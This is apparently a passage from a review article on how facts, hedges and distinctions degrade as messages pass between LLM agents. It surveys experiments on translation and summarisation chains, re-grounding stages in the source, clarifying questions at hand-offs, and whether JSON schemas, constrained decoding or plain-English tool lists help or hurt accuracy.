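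Accuracy also declined, though more steadily, when the models rephrased 30 news articles in English instead of translating them, even with instructions to keep the full meaning. In the translation chains, a stricter prompt helped, as did a lower temperature, the setting that controls how much chance enters into the choice of each token. With the temperature close to zero, accuracy in chains through French dropped slightly in the first two rounds and then levelled off, while at the highest setting it kept falling.

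Mohamed and colleagues conclude that distortion is unavoidable, but the near-zero setting almost stopped it, and there was hardly any in Zeng's strong relay. They tested only prose, so their results do not show whether a schema would have kept the details about the driver, the slabs and the fine correct.

### Relays that choose what matters

Even a strong model loses most of a text if its instructions encourage it to leave things out. In *Lost Before Translation*, Ghafouri and Ferrara (2026) built chains of 100 calls to Google's Gemini 3.0 Flash. The prompt at each step told the model to "Share the important parts of this information with the next AI agent", so the model had to decide what to omit.

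The first study started with a 195-word news story, written for the experiment, about a city's plan to renovate three libraries. It contained 26 facts that the researchers could track. On average, 8.8 survived to the end of the chain, and most of the others disappeared in the first 20 steps. The text shrank to about 50 words. As the theory predicts, the lost facts did not come back when the researchers asked the model, in a last prompt, to present the message to a human reader.

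The name of the city survived in every chain, while quotations, percentages and expressions of doubt disappeared within a few steps. In the original, a councilman who opposed the plan argued that its budget was "likely to increase". If a message drops "likely" but keeps the claim, a later component receives a prediction as if it were a fact. The shortened message gives no sign of this omission, which is serious for a receiver that has to decide how far to trust the statement.

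In a second study, which tracked confidence directly, Ghafouri and Ferrara wrote ten texts about artificial sweeteners that gave the same facts in wording that ranged from very tentative to absolutely certain. The texts initially scored between 2.4 and 7.2 on a ten-point scale of assertiveness. After 100 steps they had converged on about 4.4, with 0.6 points between the highest and the lowest. Cautious texts became more confident and overconfident ones became milder, so a reader at the end could no longer tell speculation from an established result.

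In a third study, a balanced text described three views on how organisations should handle personal data. On average, fewer than one of the three views was still recognisable in the final texts, and only 59% of those texts still acknowledged that every option had a drawback. The chains also added numbered or bulleted lists that were not in the original, but this added structure did not keep the three views intact.

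People who read the final versions rated them as more credible and more polished than the originals, even though they remembered fewer of the facts. All the messages were prose and came from one model with fairly random sampling, so these studies cannot separate the effect of prose from that of the instruction to select. They do show that even a capable model loses details when the prompt leaves it to judge which ones matter.

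### Components that rewrite or judge

In many products, each component has a different job and changes the message on purpose. *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested a chain of three agents that turned a technical report into an advertisement. An "engineer" interpreted the report, a "designer" wrote an advertisement from that interpretation, and a "product manager" polished the result. Only the engineer saw the report, and no prompt warned the agents against changing the facts.

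A judge model scored the difference between report and advertisement from 1, for full agreement, to 10, for outright invention. A score of 4 to 6 means that the advertisement leaves out an important restriction, for example by calling a device "beach-ready" when it is waterproof only in a pool, and a score of 7 or 8 means severe inaccuracies. The average scores for five products, over three runs each, ranged from 5.67 to 7.33. Huang and colleagues counted 61 changes in all: 32 omissions, 24 exaggerations, three misrepresentations and two fabrications.

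They suspect that the drift arises because the later agents cannot check the report. The experiment does not establish this, since it has no version in which the designer sees the report or in which a single model writes the whole advertisement. Advertisements exaggerate by convention, so a single model with the full report might have exaggerated too. The study also did not compare formats.

A chain can also lose distinctions between texts when its agents assess them. In *Semantic Register Compression in Multi-Agent LLM Cascades*, Fernandez (2026) set up a chain to check political claims. The first agent rewrote the claim as a neutral report, the second assessed the report, and the third saw only the assessment and chose a label on a scale from "pants-fire" to "true". In a run on 500 claims, spread evenly over five labels, the chain called 62.8% of them "half-true" and 28.6% "barely-true".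 A single model with direct access to the claims used the labels more evenly.

To find the step responsible, Fernandez used an embedding model, a program that represents texts as points in space and places those with similar meanings close together. The average distance between claims with different labels measures how distinct the categories remain. The neutral report left this distance almost unchanged, but the assessment reduced it by 10.3%. With the same design, the distance fell by 28.2% for film reviews and 9.1% for descriptions of emergency patients. The first version of the paper reported 41.7% for the political claims because the prompts were in Italian while the claims were in English.

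Rewriting a claim thus did little harm, while assessing it brought true and false claims closer together. Fernandez then varied the second agent's instructions. Asking for arguments on both sides cut the distance between true and false claims by 28.3%, while asking the agent only to forward the report preserved it. Asking for evidence in the claim's favour increased the distance by almost half but pushed the final labels towards "mostly-true" and "true", so a larger distance did not mean a better decision.

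One variant replaced the written assessment with a score from 1 to 10, the only test of a non-prose message among these studies of drift. The distance fell by 21.5%, more than with an ordinary critical assessment in the same series. This suggests that expressing a judgement as a number can lose as much as expressing it in a paragraph, but the result is hard to interpret. Embedding models measure the similarity of sentences, and the distance between "3" and "8" as text may have little to do with how differently the next agent would understand them.

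### A chain that can look back

The main result of *Hallucination Cascade* (Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues, 2026) is evidence against errors multiplying from one agent to the next, despite what the title suggests. Agents answered factual questions on ten topics, such as DNA and the Roman Empire, and each agent revised the answers before it. Every agent saw the original question and all the earlier answers, so this was not strictly a relay. The task was to improve a text rather than copy it, and every message was prose.

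In chains of three agents, a score for unsupported claims fell from 0.422 in the first answer to 0.272 in the last, on a scale from 0 to 1. Factual accuracy also fell slightly, from 0.789 to 0.769. Jamshidi and colleagues followed individual claims from one agent to the next. The next agent corrected or weakened about 55% of them, made 7.3% worse and overcorrected 3.8%. It deleted another 11.4%, so some of the drop in the unsupported-claims score came from leaving claims out.

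The choice of models also explains part of the result. In the main runs, GPT-5.3's average is identical to the first position's and Llama-3-70B's is identical to the third's, which implies that GPT-5.3 always wrote the first answer and Llama the last. When the researchers changed the order, the final score was 0.263 or 0.271 with Llama last, and 0.326 or 0.338 with GPT-5.3 last. Both GPT-5.3 scores are still below its average of 0.418 in first position, so the chain does seem to have helped, though by less than the headline numbers suggest.

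### What an order to be accurate does

The wording of a prompt can decide whether a chain looks reliable. *The PIMMUR Principles* (2026), a critique of experiments that use LLMs to simulate human groups, repeats an earlier telephone game with a chain of 15 agents. The original prompt for each agent included an instruction to pass the message on "as accurately as possible". Without that phrase, the similarity between the message and its source fell significantly faster.

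They also told a third group of agents to be as inaccurate as possible. This group's decline did not differ significantly from that of the group with no instruction about accuracy. This does not show that the two groups behaved alike, because the difference was close to the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.079) and the experiment measured similarity of meaning, not the number of facts recovered.

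The accuracy instruction spoils a simulation of human gossip, because people do not receive one, but it is an easy improvement to a travel-booking system. In Zeng's weak relay, the exact wording of 81.5% of the facts survived six hops in prose with the precision instruction, compared with 70.7% in free prose. The gap between a careful instruction and none could be wider, because even the free-prose prompt asked for the complete brief.

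### Why some chains keep the facts and others lose them

Some of the apparent conflict between these results arises because the chains had different tasks. DeepSeek kept nearly everything when Zeng instructed it to reproduce everything. Gemini, also a capable model, lost two-thirds of the facts when prompted for the important parts. Zeng makes a similar comparison with an experiment by Ao and colleagues, in which accuracy fell from 90.7% to 22.5% over five stages. Zeng argues that such a collapse requires either a weak relay or components that must transform the content. Mohamed and colleagues' chains fit this account because they used small models and involved translation.

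Most hand-offs in working systems change the information being passed. The planner in the travel-booking system, for example, has to decide what the worker needs to know. Zeng's figure of 97.3% is therefore better read as what a strong model can achieve under favourable conditions than as a forecast for such a system.

The number of hops is also a poor guide to the total loss. Gemini's chains went from 26 facts to about 9 in 20 steps, losing roughly 5% per step. At that rate, less than one fact would have been left after 100 steps, but 8.8 remained. Once a message has shrunk to its main points, the next model has little left to cut. The key-value lines in Zeng's strong chains likewise lost facts at the first conversion and then held steady. But a weak model makes new copying errors at every hop. A designer with strong models should therefore worry most about the step that first summarises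 or converts the source, while a designer with weak models also has to keep the chain short.

Zeng's comparison suggests that a strong relay loses almost nothing by using prose, and that a weak relay over a few hops may do better with carefully instructed prose than with JSON. The studies that found heavy drift don't show whether structure would have prevented it, because apart from Fernandez's numerical score they tested only prose. A schema with a required field for restrictions might have carried the words "pool only" as far as the advertising designer, but the designer could still have left them out of the advertisement. Re-grounding might have helped more, by letting the product manager compare the final text with the report. None of these studies ran the same transforming chain in prose and in a schema, with and without access to the source, which would be needed to separate the effects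 of the two remedies.

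## Experiments on what senders omit and receivers miss

Bu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *The Decomposition Tax*, ran something close to that missing experiment. They split mathematics problems across chains of model calls and ran each chain in two versions. In the strict version, only the first stage read the problem, and each later stage saw only the previous stage's output. In the full version, every later stage also received the original problem, so each hand-off included re-grounding. Both versions used the same model, stages, instructions and cap on output length. The difference in accuracy, which they call the *decomposition tax*, measures what a chain loses when later stages can't see the original problem.

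### What hiding the problem costs

The tests covered 21 open-weight models (models anyone can download and run) with 1 to 24 billion parameters. Each attempted 200 problems from GSM-Hard, a set of school word problems with awkward numbers, and 200 harder competition problems from MATH-500. The main chain has four stages. The first lists the quantities and the question, a later one writes out the arithmetic, and the last gives the answer in a fixed format.

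Google's gemma-3-12B had the largest tax, 40.5 points on MATH-500, where it solved 15.0% of the problems in the strict version and 55.5% in the full version. Of the 20 models that could run at the same output limit, 17 had a tax clearly above zero on MATH-500, and 16 had one on GSM-Hard. A newer and stronger model, gemma-4-12B, solved 86.5% of MATH-500 in a single call but still had a tax of 37.0 points.

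Re-grounding also makes prompts longer, which might change a model's behaviour regardless of what the extra text contains. To check this, Bu and colleagues tested a placebo on GSM-Hard that kept the problem's layout and at most one of its words, with blanks in place of the rest. Accuracy with the placebo was between 0.5 and 1.0 points lower than in the strict version on the three models tested. Showing half of the problem's words recovered almost none of the lost accuracy, and showing three-quarters recovered between 15% and 40% of it. That makes sense for mathematics, where a single missing condition can make a problem unsolvable.

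The study did not run a placebo on MATH-500, where the largest losses occurred, or test what the strict chain could do with extra tokens for reasoning. But more reasoning could not restore a condition that the message had dropped.

Where a single call beat the strict chain by more than five points, re-grounding recovered a median of 63% of the gap. Averaged over all the tests, the full version still scored 7.0 points lower than a single call. For problems like these, a developer who can fit the whole task into one call should probably do so. The loss from chaining matters when a constraint such as input length or a division between departments forces the developer to split the task.

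### A tidy list that cost more than a paragraph

Bu and colleagues then changed the instruction to one stage of a three-stage chain. One version asked for "the numerical quantities given and exactly what is asked", and the other also asked for "every relationship stated between them". Each version came in two forms, one requesting a restatement in plain prose and the other "a clean structured list". For gemma-3-12B on MATH-500, the four combinations had these taxes, in percentage points:

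| What the stage had to keep | Prose | List |
|---|---|---|
| Quantities, question and relationships | 4.5 | 7.0 |
| Quantities and question only | 11.5 | 36.5 |

Lists lost more points than prose, mainly when the instruction did not ask for the relationships. The difference was 25.0 points in that case, compared with only 2.5 points when the instruction did ask for them.

The experiment does not establish why, but an example suggests a reason. Suppose a problem says one tank holds 40 litres and a second holds 15 litres less than twice as much. A list of quantities might read "40 litres; 15 litres; find the volume of the second tank". Each entry is correct, but nobody could solve the problem from this list because it omits how the numbers are related. Someone restating the problem in a sentence has to connect the numbers somehow, and will probably include the relationship even if not told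 to.

Adding the clause about relationships reduced the loss from using a list for all nine models tested on MATH-500 and for three of the four tested on GSM-Hard. The effect of the form was less consistent. On MATH-500, the loss averaged 5.2 points more with a list than with prose, and it was larger with a list for seven of the nine models. On GSM-Hard, the difference was within 5 points of zero for three of the four models. Gemma-3-12B thus shows an extreme form of a pattern that is generally weaker.

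The phrase "numerical quantities" may also cause some of the loss. Many MATH-500 problems depend on facts that are not quantities, such as the shape of a figure, so a model that follows the instruction exactly will omit them. When Bu and colleagues removed the mathematical vocabulary from the three-stage chain, the tax on the condensed list fell by 11.5 to 35.0 points on each of the seven models that had one. The same change to a four-stage chain left the tax in place on four of five models, so the wording cannot explain all of the loss.

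The lists in this experiment were text that a model had arranged as lists. No software checked them against a schema, so the result does not show that JSON or typed values cause larger losses than prose. It does suggest that a schema could do harm if it had fields for quantities but none for relationships, because it would force the sender into the worst combination in the table, much as the payroll schema left no place for the visa condition. With a required field for relationships, the loss might be closer to 7.0 points, but the experiment did not include such a schema.

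### Why the source has to come after the loss

Showing the source to every stage lengthens every call, so a developer may want to show it to only one. The first stage seems a natural choice, since all the later ones depend on it. Bu and colleagues tested this in a chain where the first stage restated the problem fully in prose, the second condensed the restatement into a list, and the third had to solve the problem from that list.

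For gemma-3-12B on MATH-500, showing the original problem to the second stage lowered accuracy by 2.5 points. Showing it to the third stage raised accuracy by 23.5 points, nearly as much as the 25.0 points gained by showing it to every stage. Showing it to the third stage gave higher accuracy than showing it to the second for all seven models on both benchmarks. On MATH-500, showing it to the second stage slightly lowered every model's accuracy.

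The second stage already had a full restatement of the problem. It was told to condense, and it did so whether or not it could also see the original, so the third stage received the same kind of list as before. Re-grounding the third stage worked because it gave that stage the facts it was missing. It is unclear why the second stage did slightly worse when it could see the original problem.

The travel-booking system would behave similarly. If the planner's instructions tell it to pass on only the city, date and cabin, showing it the traveller's request again will not get the wheelchair into the message. Showing the request to the worker might help. The checker also receives the request after the planner has left out the wheelchair, but by then the worker has already made the booking.

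If the first hand-off condenses the information, every later stage comes after the loss. In one such chain, re-grounding the second stage helped about as much as re-grounding the third. Bu and colleagues also proposed a rule to predict which stage would lose most, based on the sender's instruction and whether the receiver was free to reason. They fixed its predictions before testing it on two new chains, and it failed on both. They now recommend re-grounding one stage at a time and measuring the gain.

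These results come almost entirely from mathematics and fairly small models. The only other task that could be measured cleanly was a letter puzzle, where the loss in accuracy was smaller than on MATH-500 in all four comparisons, though these involved only two models. The paper also cites an earlier experiment by Radhakrishnan and colleagues on ordinary question answering, where accuracy fell from 85.6% to 81.8% when a model answered each subquestion in a fresh context. That experiment changed the number of calls as well as what each call could see, but it too suggests that a 40-point loss is not typical outside mathematics.

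### Asking a question at the hand-off

When a source is too long to resend with every message, a system can ask about what is missing or unclear. Lin, Yang and colleagues (2025) built a small model, AgentAsk, that reads each message between agents and decides whether to ask a question before the work continues, which agent to ask, and what to say. It learned first from a stronger model's examples, then from rewards for questions that made further ones unnecessary. The training also penalised frequent questions.

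To design it, they went through 824 logs of multi-agent runs and sorted the errors in the messages into four types. They later measured how often one question settled each type when AgentAsk worked on benchmark tasks:

| Type of error | Share of errors in the logs | Settled by one question |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong or malformed content | 36.8% | 75.4% |
| Missing detail | 29.1% | 82.5% |
| Name or pronoun taken to mean different things | 27.3% | 58.3% |
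| Task unsuited to the agent's role | 6.8% | 49.5% |

Missing details are omissions, and disagreements over what a name refers to are a kind of ambiguity. By this count, ambiguity accounts for a little over a quarter of the errors, and wrong content for more than a third. Asking a question settled omissions more often than ambiguities, perhaps because an agent that has left out a unit can easily supply it, while two agents that use a name differently may not notice. An error counted as settled if AgentAsk determined that no further question was needed at that hand-off, whether or not the answer was correct.

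Lin and colleagues added AgentAsk to four existing multi-agent systems and tested them on five benchmarks in mathematics, general knowledge and programming. Average scores rose by between 3.29 and 3.45 points. When GPT-5, a much larger model, asked the questions instead, they rose by between 4.40 and 4.69 points. The abstract gives AgentAsk's gain as up to 4.69%, which matches the largest GPT-5 gain. AgentAsk was considerably cheaper than GPT-5. In one system, on school mathematics problems, it increased response time by 8% and cost by about 5%, compared with 29% and 34% for GPT-5.

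Some of the improvement may come from having another model look over the work, rather than from obtaining the missing information. The main comparison cannot separate these effects because it has no condition in which a second model reviews the message without asking questions. A question is useful only if the agent that receives it knows the answer or can find it.

### Agents that have the facts and still fail

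In the small review test by Ao and colleagues, the reviewers that saw only reports made the best decisions those reports allowed, so their errors came from missing information. In other experiments, agents failed even when they had all the information they needed.

*SILO-BENCH* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) divided data equally among teams of 2 to 100 agents and required every agent to submit the answer for the whole set, such as its largest number or a sorted list. It tested 30 tasks with six team sizes, three models and three ways of communicating: direct messages, broadcasts and shared files. For comparison, a single agent received all the data. On the simplest tasks, gpt-oss-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, succeeded 96.7% of the time alone and 82.0% as a team of two. On tasks where any agent might need data from any other, its success rate fell from 80.0% alone to 41.0% as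 a team of two. With enough data for 50 agents, the single agent solved 26.7% of these harder tasks and the team solved none.

Liu and colleagues conclude that agents exchange information well but cannot combine it. One of their arguments relies on a score for partly correct answers. On the simplest tasks, DeepSeek-V3.1 had a partial score of 88.0% but a success rate of only 62.0%, which they take to mean that the agents held nearly all the necessary information. This does not follow, because the partial score on these tasks counts answers that are close to the right one, and an agent that never heard from a few of the others could still come close.

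Their review of about 300 runs is better evidence. According to the logs, in 28.6% of the runs an agent received all the data but still calculated the wrong answer, such as 619 instead of 620. In 37.2%, an agent submitted its answer too early. One agent answered 208 after contacting only 28 of 100 agents, when the correct answer was 114. In 29.9%, agents submitted conflicting answers. These categories overlap, and the percentages are shares of all the runs reviewed, about half of which succeeded.

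In the early submissions, the agent stopped collecting facts that were available, so these failures are not quite omissions by a sender. Ordinary software could prevent many of them by counting the reports before it accepts an answer. Each message would need only a sender's name, and the rest could remain prose. The calculation errors need a different remedy, such as a program that does the arithmetic.

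### Two agents with half a puzzle each

*The Collaboration Tax* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied conversations between two agents that each had half of the information needed to solve a puzzle. It compared the pair's score with that of one agent that had all the information and could revise its answer once. The 32 tasks included mazes, questions about networks, and puzzles in which an assignment had to satisfy several constraints. For all 11 models, the loss was largest on the spatial tasks. Overall, the weakest models lost about half of their solo score, and more capable models lost less. On the constraint puzzles, pairs of Claude Sonnet 4.5 or DeepSeek-V4-Pro did better than one agent with the complete puzzle.

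Sun and colleagues looked for four habits in the transcripts: making only claims that one of the two views supports, asking the partner for specific facts, writing down the combined information, and rechecking the answer before accepting it. Two-thirds of the failed conversations lacked at least two of these. An LLM labelled the transcripts, and its labels agreed moderately to substantially with those of human experts.

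Agents can obtain missing information by asking for it, and use it by combining and rechecking it. In a logic puzzle, two agents running on GPT-4o-mini took turns announcing clues but never asked each other for the facts they lacked, and they filled in only one of the 12 cells correctly. In a maze, an agent wrote out a combined map, proposed a route and ended the conversation in the same message, so its partner had no chance to check the route.

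Adding instructions for all four habits to the prompt recovered 38.3% of the lost performance. Recovery was 18.4% without the instruction to ask questions and 9.9% without the instruction to recheck. The intervals around these figures are too wide to rank the instructions reliably, but the results suggest that the pairs had trouble both obtaining information and using it.

The tasks were also ambiguous because two agents could describe the same square with different coordinate systems. In one run on a street map, an agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.5 listed its walls with the rows and columns swapped. Its partner corrected some coordinates but did not question those of the walls, and the pair planned a route around walls in the wrong places. A typed interface would not have caught this mistake, since (1, 3) and (3, 1) are both valid pairs of whole numbers, so the agents also needed a rule for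 which number came first.

### Architecture or access to information

Bu and colleagues kept the chain the same and changed what its stages could see. Many other comparisons change both the arrangement of agents and the information they see. A team with a planner and several workers may make more searches and read more documents than the single agent it is compared with. If the team does better, the reason could be its division of labour or the extra information it found. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov (2026), in *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, argue that most published comparisons have this flaw. They credit the argument to Ao and colleagues, who showed that performance figures alone cannot separate the two explanations when both the arrangement and the information change.

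Nechepurenko and Shuvalov compared five designs for a forecasting system, all using Claude Opus 4.6 with the same tools and basic prompt. The designs included independent forecasters whose estimates the software averaged, a debate, and a three-stage pipeline. Each system estimated probabilities for 100 questions from the prediction market Polymarket that were settled after the model's training data ended. They scored the forecasts with the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome. Lower is better, and a constant forecast of 50% scores 0.25. The five designs scored between 0.153 and 0.181, and no difference between any two was statistically significant after correction for the number of comparisons.

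Architecture may still make a difference. The paper estimates that confirming the largest gaps would take about 400 to 500 questions. The designs also used different amounts of computation, from about 15,000 to 55,000 tokens per question. The pipeline scored best, but each of its stages could see the original question and the tool results, so its score is weak evidence of how well a relay that passes on only the previous message would do.

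Extra computation can mislead in the same way as extra information. *PACE* reanalyses 516 multi-agent configurations from nine studies to separate the effects of coordination from those of repeated attempts and longer reasoning. In one of the studies, debates among five agents averaged 71.5% accuracy, compared with 67.0% for a single run of the model. But a majority vote among five separate runs, with no communication, reached 74.7%.

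Comparisons of message formats can go wrong in the same way. If a developer replaces paragraphs with a schema and adds a required field for a fact that the paragraphs often left out, the system may improve because of the added fact rather than the schema. With gemma-3-12B, asking for the relationships prevented a loss of 29.5 points, even though the message was still a list.

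## Experiments that compare free text with schemas in one exchange

*Let Me Speak Freely?* (Tam, Wu and colleagues, 2024) started a long argument over whether a schema makes a model reason worse. Tam and colleagues put the same questions to five models, including GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 3 8B, under four format rules. These models had to work out an answer, whereas Zeng's relays only had to copy facts into a format. The strictest rule was JSON mode, a setting that makes the model produce valid JSON. The second asked for JSON in the prompt without enforcing it. Under the third, the model answered in prose and then converted its answer to the required format. Under the loosest, it answered only in prose.

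Stricter format rules usually lowered scores on three reasoning tasks: school mathematics, joining the last letters of four names, and working out who holds which object after a series of swaps. On tasks that ask for a label, such as picking a diagnosis from 49 diseases, JSON mode often matched or beat prose. Tam and colleagues suggest that JSON mode helped by limiting the answers a model could give.

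Some of the losses on reasoning had simple causes. On the last-letters task, GPT-3.5 Turbo in JSON mode always filled in the answer field before the reason field. A model writes from left to right, so the reasoning came too late to affect the answer. On school mathematics, Claude 3 Haiku scored 87.0% when the prompt asked for JSON of any kind and 23.4% when it also specified the fields. But software could not parse 60% of Haiku's JSON on that task, which may account for much of the fall. Broken JSON does not explain all the losses, since Llama's last-letters answers almost always parsed and a gap of 38 points remained.

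### Replies about the prompts

Kurt replied in *Say What You Mean* on behalf of .txt, which makes software for structured output. One of the JSON-mode prompts for the last-letters task required Llama to use "the tool", but did not describe any tool, list any fields or mention JSON. Llama scored below 10% on this task in JSON mode, against about 70% in prose. Prose also benefited from lenient parsing, because Tam and colleagues used Claude to extract the final answer from each response. On one set of recorded prose answers, accuracy was 35% with a strict text-matching rule and 57% with Claude.

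Kurt rewrote the prompts, showed Llama the fields it had to fill, and ran the three tasks again. Llama's score rose from 77% without enforcement to 78% with it on school mathematics, from 73% to 77% on last letters, and from 41% to 44% on the swaps. On the first two tasks the prompt asked for JSON in both runs, so those scores show the effect of enforcement and do not compare JSON with prose. In a separate last-letters run that asked for prose, Llama scored 65% or 66%, depending on how leniently Kurt's software parsed the answers. The gains from enforcement are small (four points on last letters is six answers out of 150), and Kurt's employer has an interest in the result, but the rerun shows that poor prompts caused most of Llama's deficit.

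In *Structured Outputs Can Hurt the Performance of LLMs*, Castillo (2024) asked for prose instead of JSON in the unenforced runs. He reached a similar result for Llama, then tested GPT-4o-mini the same way. For that model, prose and enforced schemas scored about the same on mathematics and last letters, but on the swaps prose scored 95.1% and an enforced schema 89.8%. Adding three worked examples to the prompt widened the gap, to 92.7% against 65.9%. Better prompts therefore removed the disadvantage of enforced schemas for Llama but not for GPT-4o-mini.

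### The request and the enforcement

JSON mode combines a request for a format with software that enforces it through *constrained decoding*. At each step, a model gives every next token a probability. Constrained decoding sets the probability of any token that would break the format's grammar to zero and scales up the rest. Suppose the cabin field in the travel-booking system accepts only ECONOMY or BUSINESS, each a single token, and the model gives ECONOMY 60%, BUSINESS 20% and "cheapest" 20%. With "cheapest" ruled out, ECONOMY rises to 75% and BUSINESS to 25%.

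Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, prove that this step cannot make the right answer less likely, provided that the prompt, the required format and the preceding reasoning stay the same and the grammar permits the right answer. Let Z₁ be the total probability of the permitted tokens at the first step of the right answer, Z₂ the total at the second step, and so on:

P(right answer, constrained) = P(right answer, free) ÷ (Z₁ × Z₂ × … × Z_T)

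Z is never greater than 1, so dividing by it cannot reduce the probability. The cabin example has one step with a Z of 0.8, so the probability rises from 0.60 to 0.60 ÷ 0.8 = 0.75. The proof counts a correct answer in the wrong format as wrong, so some of the gain is only in readability. It also takes the reasoning as given, so it does not cover a model that has to reason inside a JSON field.

In their experiments, Qwen3.5-9B reasoned in prose about the last-letters task, and a second model converted the result to JSON. Accuracy was 89.6% without constrained decoding and 91.6% with it. When Qwen3.5-9B had to reason inside a JSON field, its accuracy averaged 77% and varied widely between prompts. Qwen3-8B, however, scored higher when it reasoned inside the JSON. The most dependable gains, of up to 17.4 points, came from rules about the answer itself, such as requiring exactly four letters.

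*The Format Tax* (Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2026) compared free prose with JSON, XML, Markdown and LaTeX in six open-weight models on competition mathematics, graduate science and logic puzzles. Just asking for a format lowered accuracy by 3.9 points on average. Enforcing the format lowered accuracy by another 1.6 points but raised the share of well-formed answers from 55.7% to 92.2%.

Lee and colleagues found that 71% of the formatted answers were shorter than the prose answers to the same questions. Right answers most often became wrong where the two versions differed most in length, which suggests that the format compressed or redirected the visible reasoning. When the model answered in prose and then converted the answer in a second call, accuracy significantly improved in 42 of 72 comparisons and fell in two. The second call roughly doubled the number of tokens.

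Three newer commercial models, Claude Haiku 4.5, Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5.4-nano, lost little or no accuracy when asked for a particular format. Enforced JSON did not hurt Haiku or Grok, and GPT-5.4-nano handled it too. But enforced XML cut GPT-5.4-nano's mathematics score by 59 points, because the model filled the answer field with phrases such as "Proceed to solve by algebraic constraints." These models are all smaller than their makers' flagships, so the results probably overstate how much format requirements hurt the strongest models of late 2026.

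*Inference for Reasoning Models* (November 2026) reports the opposite split between requesting a format and enforcing it. Asking three open-weight models for JSON changed accuracy by between −5.7 and +3.4 points. Enforcing it lowered accuracy by 1.2 points for Qwen3-8B, 4.4 for gpt-oss-20b and 25.3 for Llama-3.1-8B. An even worse early score for Qwen came from a run that had cut its thinking short. The loss from enforcement thus depends heavily on the model and on how the surrounding software applies the grammar, so a developer has to measure it on the system in question.

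Much of the disagreement arises because formats differ in how much reasoning they allow. On hard mathematics problems in *Capacity, Not Format* (2026), GPT-4o-mini scored 60% in free text. It scored nine points lower in JSON mode without a schema, a difference that was not statistically significant. With a long schema in the prompt, it scored 34%. When forced to reply with a function call, it wrote only the arguments, without reasoning first, and scored 10%. The harm to reasoning is therefore largely avoidable, because the model can reason first, in prose or in hidden thinking, and then fill in the fields.

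### Valid objects with wrong contents

Very small models have more trouble with enforced schemas. In *The Constraint Tax*, Ray (2026) tested three models with fewer than two billion parameters on arithmetic, logic and similar puzzles. Enforcing a schema raised the share of valid outputs from 61.5% to 100% but lowered the share of right answers from 19.7% to 11.0%. The share of outputs that were both right and usable by a program barely changed, at 12.0% without enforcement and 11.0% with it. But errors were harder to notice with enforcement, because the share of outputs that were valid but wrong rose from 49.5% to 88.9%.

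In Ray's calendar test, a model with 1.5 billion parameters turned 200 meeting requests into calendar entries. It got 91.5% of the entries right when the software didn't enforce the schema and 48.0% when it did. Broken JSON doesn't explain the difference, because every entry was valid in both conditions. For one request, a 30-minute meeting with Leo, the entry had the right date, time, person and topic but a duration of 180 minutes, which a calendar program would accept.

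Nguyen and colleagues' proof would rule out such a large loss if the two runs differed only in the blocked tokens. But the proof covers a single correct string of tokens, while a correct JSON object can vary in spacing or field order. A grammar may block the version that the model would have written, which could explain the loss here. The result may also reflect a quirk of one model with one schema, since 102 of the 104 errors were in the duration field alone.

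Large models make errors of this kind too. *The Structured Output Benchmark* (2026) tested how well 21 models extract information from text into JSON. GPT-5.4 scored 0.999 out of 1 for producing valid JSON but 0.825 for putting the right values in it. Across all models, value scores ranged from 0.693 to 0.830. These results show that a successful parse is weak evidence that the values are correct. They do not show that JSON caused the errors, because the benchmark has no prose condition.

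### Choosing tools with YES and NO

The strongest published case for natural language over JSON concerns *tool calling*, in which a model selects a tool for software to run. Normally the model writes a JSON object with the tool's name and arguments. *Natural Language Tools* (Johnson, Pain and West, 2025) replaced this object with a list in plain English. Given a customer's message to a music venue, the model first wrote down its thinking, then wrote YES or NO beside each of seven tools, such as "Past Purchases" and "Talk to a Human". Ordinary software read the list and ran the chosen tools.

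Across ten models and 6,400 trials, the new method raised the share of trials with exactly the right set of tools from 69.1% to 87.5%. Open-weight models gained 26.1 points on average and closed ones 10.6. GPT-5 went from 85.9% to 92.2%. The method also used fewer tokens, 905 per trial instead of 1,319.

The experiment changed much more than the notation, though. Only the English prompt told the model to think first. It also made tool selection a separate step and required a verdict on every tool, which makes it harder to overlook one. A JSON object with a field for thinking and a true-or-false field for each tool would have shared all these features, but Johnson and colleagues did not test one.

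The output was hardly free text either, because the model answered YES or NO for each item on a fixed list, which a typed interface would represent as a row of booleans. None of the tools took parameters, so the model never had to supply anything like the airport, date and cabin that the airline's booking program needs. The 6,400 trials also repeated just 32 different messages, half of them from a mental health service, which limits the variety they cover.

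Somma, Plante and Premji (2026), in *The Remarkable Effectiveness of Providing AI Agents with Natural Language Tools*, repeated the experiment with their own software, 14 models and 8,560 trials. Accuracy was 47.4% with JSON and 62.3% with the English list, and errors such as failed calls fell from 755 to 51. But two models produced 627 of the 755 errors. One, Mistral 7B, has no built-in support for tool calling, and the other, a Qwen model, failed on 307 of its 320 JSON trials.

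Those two models also affect the accuracy figures. Somma and colleagues counted a condition as 0% if at least 70 of its 80 trials ended in errors. This is reasonable, since a model that nearly always fails is of no use, but it lowers the JSON average from 51.9% to 47.4%. If the other 12 models count equally, their average gain is about 8.5 points, and the individual results vary widely:

| Model | JSON | English list | Change in points |
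|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 18.8% | 61.9% | +43.1 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 69.7% | 90.0% | +20.3 |
| GPT-5 | 80.3% | 81.9% | +1.6 |
| Kimi K2 | 67.8% | 67.2% | −0.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (partial data) | 82.1% | 48.3% | −33.7 |

Kimi K2 had gained more than 50 points in the original study, and Gemini 2.5 Pro had gained 12.2. These reversals suggest that the results depend on both the format and how each provider's service handles tool calls. Together, the studies support plain YES-or-NO lists for models that handle JSON tool calls badly, but they don't show that a paragraph of prose is a better way to pass on a booking.

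### Program code in place of JSON

Another alternative to JSON is a short program. *The Bitter Lesson of Tool Calling* (Patel, Sen and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models from Anthropic and OpenAI on writing Python scripts that called the tools as functions. To find the circumference of a circle and the area of a square, for example, a model wrote one script with two function calls instead of two JSON objects. On 309 tasks from a standard benchmark, code matched or beat JSON for 11 of the 14 models. GPT-5.6-Terra's score rose from 73.5% with JSON to 84.1% with code.

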